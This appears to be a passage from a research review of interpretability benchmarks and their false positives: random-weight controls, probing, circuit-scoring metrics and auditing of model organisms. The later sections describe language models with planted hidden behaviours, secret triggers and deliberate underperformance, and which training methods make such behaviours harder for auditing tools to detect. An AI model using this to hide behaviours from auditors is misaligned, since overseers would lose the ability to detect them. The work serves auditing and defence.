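The watermark experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues is a harder test, because a method has to tell apart two groups of properly trained networks that differ only in whether the watermark was informative.

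### Untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the random-weight test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent, then use that description to judge which marked words in a text activate it. The AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model but were further apart on the smaller ones.

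This looks like a false positive, but a random network still passes on structure from its input. Suppose the input *x* is a sum of sparse features, so that *x* = *Dz*, where *z* says which features are active and the columns of *D* are their directions. After multiplication by a random matrix *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The same features are active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE latent for the word "dog" in a random network may therefore describe that network correctly, but it doesn't show that the network has learned the concept.

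In a stricter control, Heap and colleagues replaced every word's input with fresh random noise, so "dog" looked different each time it occurred. The interpretability score fell almost to chance. This shows that the score can detect the absence of structure, but not whether any structure present came from training.

Entropy can help distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activations are spread across different words. It is 0 bits if a latent responds to a single word and 2 bits if it responds equally to four. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that those layers hold more abstract features. In the random models, latents in all layers tended to respond to only one or a few words. Entropy was also high in the noise control, where there was nothing to find, so it is useful only together with a score on which the noise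 control does poorly.

Other scores separate trained and random networks better. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a fully trained Pythia-1B did significantly better than those trained on a random version on most supervised tests, especially sparse probing. They did only slightly better on interpretability, and worse on targeted probe perturbation, one of the two tests that Chanin recommends abandoning. But an ordinary classifier also usually gets less information from a random network's activations, so a lower probing score may be due more to the network than to the SAE.

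### Methods that can find anything

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property from its own training examples, even if the network doesn't use it. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed detecting this with *control tasks*, in which they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A good probe should do well on the real property and badly on the arbitrary one. High accuracy on the control task is a false positive, and a larger gap between the two accuracies is stronger evidence that the real result reflects the activations rather than the probe's own learning.

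Interchange interventions have the same problem when researchers use flexible, non-linear maps to look for variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can make any network appear to follow any algorithm. For example, it could appear to find a carry variable in a network that can't add. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and change the activations to produce the required output.

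Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. Their maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though the networks had learned nothing. They also found near-perfect maps for trained Pythia models that were too small to do the task.

The theorem doesn't apply if the maps have to be linear. But a linear map could miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly, which is one possible explanation for the low scores on the carry. Arad and colleagues therefore call for additional checks on flexible methods. One sensible check is to train the same map on a random network and see whether it scores as well. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on, so the complexity of the map might distinguish learned structure better than the score does.

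### Supplying a missing fact

Researchers can also test the reasons that models state for their decisions. A stated reason may have nothing to do with the decision, as with the Pando models, which were trained to give false reasons. Rastogi studied reasons that make a testable prediction, in which a model says it rejected a candidate because some fact is missing from the candidate's profile.

Six open language models answered questions by choosing among four or six candidates, each with a short profile. They also named a candidate they had ruled out and described what its profile lacked. In a pilot, about 32% of the claims that a specific fact was missing were false. The profile did contain the fact, so the difference the model gave as its reason did not exist.

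When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again in a new conversation. For example, Llama 3.1 8B rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. After Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, Llama chose that film. Llama kept its original choice when Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence instead, or added either sentence to the profile of a film Llama had not mentioned.

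That item gave the result we would expect if the stated reason mattered, but the overall results were less clear. The table covers the three models that Rastogi tested with both four and six candidates. The first number in each cell counts the questions on which only the first edit made the model choose the edited candidate, and the second counts those on which only the second edit did.

| First edit against second edit | Four candidates | Six candidates |
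|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 25 to 7 | 32 to 15 |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 | 22 to 5 |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected against unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 | 36 to 9 |

Only three comparisons in this table (25 to 7, 22 to 5 and 36 to 9) are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With four candidates, there were about 380 questions, and the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, by roughly 5 percentage points. On the other three models, neither comparison of the missing fact with the irrelevant sentence was significant.

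The strongest result, 36 to 9, involves no relevant fact. The same irrelevant sentence had more effect in the rejected candidate's profile, perhaps because that candidate was already the model's second choice. An irrelevant edit is therefore not a neutral baseline, and researchers need to compare it with a relevant edit in the same place.

Even then, the two sentences differ in more than relevance. The missing fact came from another candidate's profile, while the irrelevant sentence nearly always came from elsewhere in the dataset. The irrelevant sentences were also less natural for the models. In the third of questions where the two sentences were closest in naturalness, the four-option effect on the rejected candidate was weaker and no longer significant. Because several variables changed at once, Rastogi concludes that the comparison limits the size of the effect but does not establish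 it.

The program that scored the models' answers sometimes recorded a model's choice as the candidate it had just rejected. This happened in 17.1% of the answers that Rastogi could check. Without a correction, the error would have produced more false positives, with six of the study's twelve comparisons significant instead of four.

### Credit for declining to answer

When a contrast is invalid, the best response is often to decline to explain it. AuditBench gives no credit for declining. Its agent always has to guess, and every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't penalise an agent that would also invent behaviours for ordinary models. InterpBench, LIBERTy and Pando don't reward declining either, although a method can give a single component or concept a score of zero.

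A benchmark could mix valid and invalid contrasts, say 100 of each. Method A returns an answer for all 200 and is right on 80 of the valid ones. Method B returns no answer for 90 of the invalid contrasts and 20 of the valid ones, and is right on 72 of the 80 valid contrasts it does answer.

| Method | Right on valid contrasts | False positives on invalid contrasts | Correct responses out of 200 |
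|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 80 |
| B | 72% | 10% | 162 |
| Always declines | 0% | 0% | 100 |

Most benchmarks would report only the first column and so rank A above B. A single total would rank B above A, but it would also rank a method that never explains anything above A. It is therefore better to report the first two columns separately.

The invalid contrasts would also have to resemble the valid ones. If every invalid contrast came from a network with random weights, a method could learn to decline to answer whenever the weights looked untrained, and still answer confidently when a contrast in a trained network changed two variables at once.

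## How answers are scored, and what the scores reward

Even when every contrast is valid, the ranking of methods depends on how a benchmark scores their answers. In MIB, the benchmark that includes the carry task, Mueller and colleagues scored the same circuit-finding methods in two ways. They measured faithfulness on four ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown, and AUROC on one small model with a planted circuit. The two scores often rank the methods differently.

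### Faithfulness at many circuit sizes

Faithfulness is the share of the performance gap between the fully ablated network and the full one that a circuit closes. In MIB, ablated components take their activations from a second input with a different answer. Performance, *m*, is the network's score for the first input's answer minus its score for the second's. For example, if John gives something to Mary in the first sentence, Mary gives it to John in the second. Ablating a component can therefore push the output towards "John", and a fully ablated network gives the second sentence's answer. Suppose *m* is 4 for the full network and −4 for the fully ablated one. A circuit with an *m* of 2 closes 6 of the 8 points between them, so its faithfulness is 0.75.

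Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a single cut-off for the edge scores by building circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share *k* of the edges, their two summary scores are

CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k* and CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*,

with *k* running from 0 to 1. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards finding components that help the network give the right answer, so higher is better. CMD (circuit–model distance) rewards matching the full network, so 0 is best. The two can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer may favour that answer more strongly than the full network does.

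The table gives a simplified example with three sizes.

| | *f* with no edges | *f* with half | *f* with all | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Method B | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

We get B's CPR by joining the three points with straight lines and adding the two areas under them: 0.5 × (0 + 1.4)/2 + 0.5 × (1.4 + 1)/2 = 0.95. We get its CMD the same way, using the distances from 1, which are 1, 0.4 and 0. B has the better CPR, and A has the better CMD.

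This also happens with real models. For Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions, a method that scores single neurons with integrated gradients had the best CPR of the seven methods tested, at 1.87, but the second-worst CMD, at 0.33. A high CPR can even indicate a poor description. The highest in MIB is 3.20, for circuits in Gemma 2 that on average closed the gap more than three times over.

Both scores also give most of their weight to large circuits. Seven of the ten sizes are at or below 10% of the edges, but that range accounts for only about a tenth of the area, while the range from 50% to 100% accounts for half. Random edges in GPT-2 get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same scores a method would get if its circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50%. A method could get a CMD of 0.03, one of the best results on GPT-2, even if its circuits failed completely at every size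 up to 2%, as long as those from 5% upwards were perfect. Planted circuits are often about that small, so a near-perfect CMD doesn't show that a method can find a small circuit.

### The same methods on a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues trained their planted model, which has six layers with four attention heads each, the same way as the InterpBench models. The table compares it with two ordinary models on the same task, which is to name the recipient in a sentence.

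| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen 2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
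| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Both integrated-gradients methods are versions of edge attribution patching (EAP). One blends the two inputs and runs the network on the result, while the other blends the activations layer by layer. Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges to keep. The information flow routes method keeps an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, and it uses no interventions.

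These figures come from the version of the paper published at ICML. Mueller and colleagues' first preprint has the same known-circuit column and the same 0.02 for exact edge patching on GPT-2, but some other results changed between the two versions. For example, the CMD of information flow routes on GPT-2 rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

Exact edge patching does best on GPT-2 but worse than random scores on the known circuit. It also has a poor CMD on Qwen, so the disagreement is partly between networks and not only between kinds of score. Besides the small number of examples, Mueller and colleagues suggest a second cause: the method measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. They point out that this explanation is incomplete, because uniform gradient sampling considers many edges at once and still isn't the best method. An AUROC of 0.28 doesn't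 mean that the measurements contain no information, since reversing the ranking would give 0.72.

The version of integrated gradients that blends inputs has the best average CPR and CMD on the ordinary models. On the known circuit, it ties with information flow routes for sixth place out of ten methods. On Qwen, the CMD of information flow routes is close to that of random scores.

The type of ablation matters too. On GPT-2, EAP does far better when it estimates the effect of swapping in activations from the second input rather than average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because their faithfulness scores also use activations from the second input. But on the known circuit, the version that uses averages is slightly ahead. CMD may therefore partly reward a method for resembling the scoring procedure. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation,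 and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that changing the ablation can reverse a ranking of methods. Their software reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness score.

A single planted model can refute a general claim, such as that measuring every edge's effect exactly will always put the true edges first, but it isn't enough to rank the methods. Random scores should average 0.5, but the three random rankings that Mueller and colleagues tried averaged 0.44, so chance noticeably affects the results on this network. The gap between 0.71 and 0.81 for the two versions of integrated gradients comes from one circuit and one trained network. Mueller and colleagues also don't report CMD for the planted model, so we can't tell whether differences between the two kinds of score come from the scores themselves or from the networks.

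Unlike faithfulness, AUROC measures whether a method has found the whole circuit. Researchers have tried to check this without a known circuit by removing the proposed one and seeing whether performance collapses. But removing just a few essential components can also cause a collapse, so a collapse is weak evidence that the proposed circuit is complete.

### Several circuits and one answer key

An answer key usually lists one circuit, even if the network contains others that work equally well. Suppose two separate routes carry the same signal and either is enough for the task. If the key lists only the first, a method that returns the second scores 0 on both precision and recall, although its circuit does the task perfectly.

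Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one small XOR network. They also trained many networks of different sizes on simple logic gates. They counted an explanation as valid if a circuit reproduced the behaviour and each of its units could stand for a logic gate. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that responded to interchange interventions as its variables should. They tried two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or which units carried it out. In the larger experiment, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

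The circuit counts overstate the variety of mechanisms, because adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a new circuit. Keeping only the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation. They also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several gates at once, at least up to four. Language models do many tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than a network trained on XOR alone.

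Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in language models. In their main task, a model sees five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to repeat the target. The words in a prompt come from the same frequency band, so they are about equally common. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used three fresh samples from each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition, which gave them 75 circuits in total.

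The circuits for different bands differed, but so did the circuits from repeated runs on the same band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the edges found in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. If a benchmark used one of the same-band circuits as its answer key and a method returned another of equal size, the method's precision and recall would be only 56%.

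To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found in only one band. Edges specialised for one band should help little on the others, but the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Edges shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers call this *phantom specialization*, meaning that the circuits look specialised but do the same thing.

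They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying an answer from the prompt or giving a memorised one. In six networks, direct ablation had already confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function.

The copying circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of edges in the circuits for rarer words. On a second task, matching a verb to its subject, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

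Another problem is that many studies test a larger circuit than the one the method proposed. If the proposed circuit includes one of an attention head's 100 outgoing edges, these studies keep the head and all 100 edges. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges.

EAP with integrated gradients, the type of method that did best in MIB, also did poorly when limited to small circuits. In the three largest models that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, it recovered only 2% to 15% of each model's accuracy with circuits the same size as ACDC's, while ACDC recovered 79% to 99%. Those circuits had roughly 3% to 9% of the edges, a range that counts for little in CMD, although the tasks and models also differed from MIB's.

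Benchmark builders can reduce the unfairness of a single answer key in several ways. They can run each method several times and keep the edges that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 points in the Pythia models. They can also test a circuit under conditions other than the one it was found under. In a very small network, they can list every circuit that works and compare an answer with the nearest one. In a larger network with a planted circuit, they can look for alternative routes before treating that circuit as the only right answer.

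### A swap that works through an unused path

When a method searches for a variable among directions in the activations, an interchange intervention can change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls such a route a dormant parallel pathway.

A made-up network with three activations shows how this can happen. The variable is either −1 or 1. The first two activations, *p* and *q*, always equal the variable, and the third, *r*, is always 0. The output is *p* + 2*r*, so it doesn't depend on *q* but would change if *r* did.

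Suppose the variable is −1 in the base input and 1 in the source. A correct swap of the variable should change the output from −1 to 1.

| What comes from the source | *p* | *q* | *r* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| *p* | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| *q* | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *r* | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The sum *q* + *r* | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row swaps a single direction that runs diagonally between *q* and *r*. The swap takes the sum *q* + *r* = 1 from the source and keeps the difference *q* − *r* = −1 from the base, which gives *q* = 0 and *r* = 1. The information about the variable comes from the unused activation *q*, and the swap moves it into *r*, where it affects the output.

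Swapping this direction gives the right output for every pair of inputs, so testing it on new pairs would not reveal the problem. Swapping *q* and *r* separately would reveal it, because neither has any effect alone. Checking for unnatural activations would also reveal it, since *r* is never 1 in normal use. A third check is to set both *q* and *r* to zero, which leaves all the network's normal answers unchanged.

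Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, one of the methods that Makelov and colleagues criticised. They argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the method's explanations remain useful for predicting and controlling a model.

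In the made-up network, the diagonal direction controls the output as well as *p* does, but only *p* explains the network's normal answers. Both directions get full marks on a score based on swaps, so a benchmark for explanations needs another test. One option is to build networks with a dormant path and check which direction each method returns.

Another remedy is to make researchers state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the absence of dormant pathways among the assumptions behind this kind of intervention. They read ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Five treated a good score as evidence for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true. They chose the ten papers by hand, so these figures don't show how common the problem is.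 They also report a second audit of 30 papers, but its coders saw only basic details such as titles and abstracts, so it is weak evidence about what the papers contain.

### Methods trained to pass the test

The carry and multiple-choice questions come from the second half of MIB, which tests methods for finding a variable. The table shows the percentage of cases in which swapping the carry, or the correct option's position, gave the required output. The first number is for the best layer, and the number in brackets is the average over all layers.

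| Variable and model | Distributed alignment search | Single neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Gemma 2 | 93 (77) | 84 (63) | 65 (51) | 77 (44) |
| Position, Llama 3.1 | 91 (77) | 73 (66) | 65 (58) | 68 (46) |
| Carry, Gemma 2 | 69 (56) | 56 (42) | 56 (42) | 34 (27) |
| Carry, Llama 3.1 | 65 (54) | 58 (47) | 55 (38) | 45 (35) |

For the carry in Gemma 2, the best-layer figure for distributed alignment search ranges from about 35% to 69% across versions of the paper.

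Distributed alignment search clearly does best, and SAE latents do no better than single neurons. Mueller and colleagues aren't surprised that distributed alignment search leads, because it is the only method that learns its directions from the causal model's answers. The neuron and SAE methods also train on those answers, but only to choose which existing neurons or latents to swap. In Llama 3.1, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the neuron method learns 4,096 numbers, one per neuron, while distributed alignment search learns 16 directions of 4,096 numbers each, or 65,536 in total. Some of its lead may come from these extra parameters.

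This test also puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because they reconstruct activations imperfectly and Mueller and colleagues leave the base input's reconstruction error in place. Even swapping every latent therefore leaves part of the activation unchanged. This may be why SAEs did worse on the multiple-choice task than swapping the whole vector in the best layer, although their average over all layers was higher. The result shows that these SAEs were less useful for the swap, but it doesn't show that their latents were the wrong features.

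Where a network appears to store an algorithm's variables can depend on how flexible a map researchers allow between the two. Sutter and colleagues, who proved that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm, tested the effect of flexibility on a small network. It received four items and had to determine whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" had the same answer. With linear maps, the variables for these two comparisons were easy to find in the first layer and much harder to find in the third. With non-linear maps, they were easy to find in all three layers. A researcher using only linear maps would conclude that the variables are mainly in the earlier layers, but the non-linear results don't support that conclusion.

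In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at about 3,000 steps. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in line with its accuracy. This supports the MIB result, because distributed alignment search uses linear maps. But Sutter and colleagues also cite studies in which such methods did better than chance on random networks, so linear maps are not fully reliable either.

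MIB lets teams submit any reversible map, linear or not, including the kind that Sutter and colleagues used on random networks. Averaging scores over layers makes this freedom a bigger problem. If a variable exists in only some layers, an accurate method should fail in the others, which lowers its average. A map flexible enough to create the match in every layer would score higher.

Testing on new examples is only a partial defence. Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Yet the maps they trained on random networks also passed on held-out examples of the same kind. A harder test would change more between training and testing. MIB's hidden test set for the sentence task uses names, objects and sentence patterns that don't appear in the public one. A benchmark could also hold back a whole type of contrast,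 for instance by training a carry map on random pairs and testing it on pairs chosen so that copying the whole answer gives the wrong result.

Limits on the map address the problem more directly. Researchers can choose the type of map before seeing results, then report how the score changes as the map becomes more complex and how the same map scores on a random network. But researchers have not agreed on how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. One proposal from that debate was to choose the probe with the shortest combined description of the probe and its errors, which penalizes extra complexity.

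Planted mechanisms also allow a check for false positives. If the builders know that a network first computes the carry in its fourth layer, they can count any success at finding it in the first three as an error. A map that finds the carry in every layer would then lose points for those three.

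## How the construction of a test model shapes the result

Planting a behaviour in a language model can also change the model in other ways. Fine-tuning on a small dataset about one subject can leave traces that a tool detects even when the model is processing something unrelated. The tool then succeeds on the test model but might miss the same behaviour in a model that learned it during ordinary training.

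### Traces in the first few words

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such marks in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others gave harmful advice, kept a word secret or preferred cats.

The researchers ran each organism and the original model on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the texts. If fine-tuning had changed only how a model discusses cakes, this average should contain little about cakes, since hardly any of the texts mention them.

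They first interpreted the average difference with Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt made of repeated words and records which words the model predicts next. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words concerned the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the kind of behaviour. They also used the difference to steer the model while it answered ordinary requests. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking began a text about a scientific method for making cakes.

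Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the agent's answers reached two of these grades.

| What the agent received | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
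| Ordinary answers, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to get. For the models trained on false facts, the agent only had to name the subject, such as baking. Most of its success therefore came from identifying the topic of the training data rather than the specific false facts.

The cause is probably overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by making baking words slightly more likely everywhere, without learning when they belong. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect after removing a harmful bias. The third became slightly worse, but no more than when the researchers replaced activations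 along other directions.

These traces seem to be specific to narrow training, since ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or none. The narrow traces were also strong enough to mask the effects of chat training, since the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the organism with a version from before both chat and narrow training.

### Leaks in the output

An auditor can also find traces of fine-tuning without reading activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. It compares the fine-tuned model's scores with the original model's on ordinary text and counts how often each token is among those whose scores rose most.

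They tried this on a model with false beliefs about baking and code comments, then grouped the tokens that tended to rise together. One group was about baking and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the synthetic documents. That group comes from how the builders formatted their training data and has nothing to do with the model's beliefs.

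*Perplexity differencing* compares whole passages instead of single tokens. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. A passage has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 20 if it gives every token a probability of 1/20. The organism continues about 10,000 three-token fragments of ordinary text, and the auditor ranks the continuations by how much lower their perplexity is under the organism than under a reference model, with the largest differences first.

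In a 2026 trial, the top 100 continuations revealed the planted behaviour in the vast majority of 76 published model organisms. Some of these models were supposed to misbehave only after a secret trigger, but did so without it. A reference model from a different family worked nearly as well as the original, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the model from before the behaviour was planted. On AuditBench, an agent given these continuations found 73% of the behaviours, while the best tool in the benchmark's own comparison found 58%.

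The method failed on a few models. For example, it did not reveal that models built to underperform on purpose were doing so, and in one case it found only a decoy habit of using double negatives.

Leaks like these are another source of the elicitation confounder, because a white-box tool may find only information that already appears in the model's output.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

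*The Model Organism Lottery* tests how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. It plants three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each: giving false baking advice (such as an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes), favouring Italian dishes when recommending food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of the military.

Six of their seven methods fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, synthetic documents or pairs of answers. The researchers used each type of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

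The seventh method, *integrated training*, plants the behaviour during DPO rather than in a separate step. The researchers put it into less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 answer pairs that OLMo's developers had used for DPO, then ran the whole stage with the altered data. Gemma's developers have not released such data, so the researchers gave Gemma an extra stage of training on OLMo's.

Combining two base models, three behaviours and seven methods gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo baking models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

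A behaviour that appears more often is probably easier to detect. The researchers therefore adjusted the length of training and the learning rate until all the versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. In the OLMo models, the rates were about 23% to 31% for baking, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. In the main results, the behaviour appeared in at most 1% of answers to unrelated prompts. The researchers also tested whether another language model could easily guess the behaviour from ordinary answers, and left out the models for which it could.

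They then tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the *Jacobian lens*, which resembles the logit lens but first estimates how a layer's activations affect the final layer. In the main comparison, they applied every tool to the difference between the test model and an earlier version without the behaviour.

The table shows the logit lens results for five OLMo models that mention submarines. The score is the total probability the lens gives to relevant words.

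| Training data | How often the behaviour appears | Score in second-last layer | Score in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Answer pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Answer pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

The behaviour is about equally common in all five test models, but the highest logit lens score in the last layer is 20 times the lowest. The order is very different one layer earlier, where the model trained on conversations alone goes from being the easiest for the lens to the hardest. A benchmark that used only this model could therefore make the lens look excellent or useless, depending on the layer. When the researchers applied the lens to the test models without subtracting the earlier version, the relevant words got a total probability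 of at most 0.000012 in the last layer.

Integrated training usually made the behaviour harder to find. With activation oracles and steering, the integrated version had the lowest or second-lowest score for almost every behaviour on both base models. The logit lens was an exception for the Italian food behaviour.

The researchers also made 96 models by *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. OLMo students learned from Gemma teachers and Gemma students from OLMo teachers, again with the behaviour at a matched strength. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% in models that had learned it directly. Accuracy for the students varied with how their teachers had learned the behaviour, from 28.9% when the teachers were trained on conversations to 21.7% with documents and 5.6% with DPO.

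Distillation also takes much less compute than integrated training, which took about four hours on four high-end processors for each model, while fine-tuning took about half an hour on one. Students of teachers fine-tuned with DPO were at least as hard to interpret as the integrated models (6.0% for the students, 10.8% for the integrated models).

One possible explanation is that the fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that makes a behaviour easy to detect, while a student learns the behaviour only from its teacher's normal writing. But distillation didn't always make the behaviour harder to detect. Some teachers were instructed to show the behaviour rather than trained to, and activation oracles did particularly well on their students. Those students also showed the behaviour more often on unrelated prompts, and some revealed it in ordinary answers, so the reason for the difference is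 unclear.

Other choices also affected the results. The submarine behaviour was harder to find when a language model had written all the training examples than when the researchers had adapted existing ones. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training method produced the hardest test. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only on the baking behaviour, which the tools were generally poor at finding anyway.

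The main results exclude sparse autoencoders because there was too little signal to compare. On general prompts, only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the level expected from noise, at 0.062 against 0.057.

### Whether ordinary data hides the traces

If narrow data causes the traces, adding ordinary data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about false facts. One ordinary text for every ten documents was enough to weaken the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade was no longer above 2 in any setting. The models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well when ordinary data was added.

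Even then, some traces remained. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture they tried, including the one with two ordinary texts per document, and their agent also got better grades. A model that is hard to audit with one tool can therefore be easier to audit with another.

*The Model Organism Lottery* found no consistent benefit from mixing in ordinary data. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, adding an equal amount of ordinary data substantially lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two cases, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. In distilled models, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points when the teacher had learned from conversations and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

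The studies may disagree because they held different things constant. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of documents about the false facts, so some of the traces may have faded because the models had learned the facts less well. The Lottery study fixed how often the behaviour appeared, which meant changing other parts of the training. For example, one OLMo model learned to favour Italian food from 256 examples, half of them ordinary, while its unmixed counterpart saw 2,560 examples at a tenth of the learning rate. The mixed model's logit lens score was 17 times higher in the second-to-last layer, but the two models differed in more than mixing.

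About 36% of the ordinary data that Lottery mixed with conversations and answer pairs consisted of duplicates, so the dataset was less varied than its size suggests.

### Test models with other damage

A model can show the planted behaviour reliably and still be a poor stand-in for a normal model. *How to train your model organism* points out that many released model organisms follow instructions less well than the models they came from and have less consistent preferences. The paper compares two models that give the same false baking advice equally often, one of which answers general questions normally while the other repeats itself.

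They also retrained 80 of the Pando models, which make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden rule, with DPO instead of the original fine-tuning. The released versions scored 85.7% as well as the original Gemma model on a test of chat quality, but only 46.7% on a measure of natural reasoning, where 100% means that a judge can't tell a Pando model's reasoning from Gemma's. Retraining significantly improved both scores.

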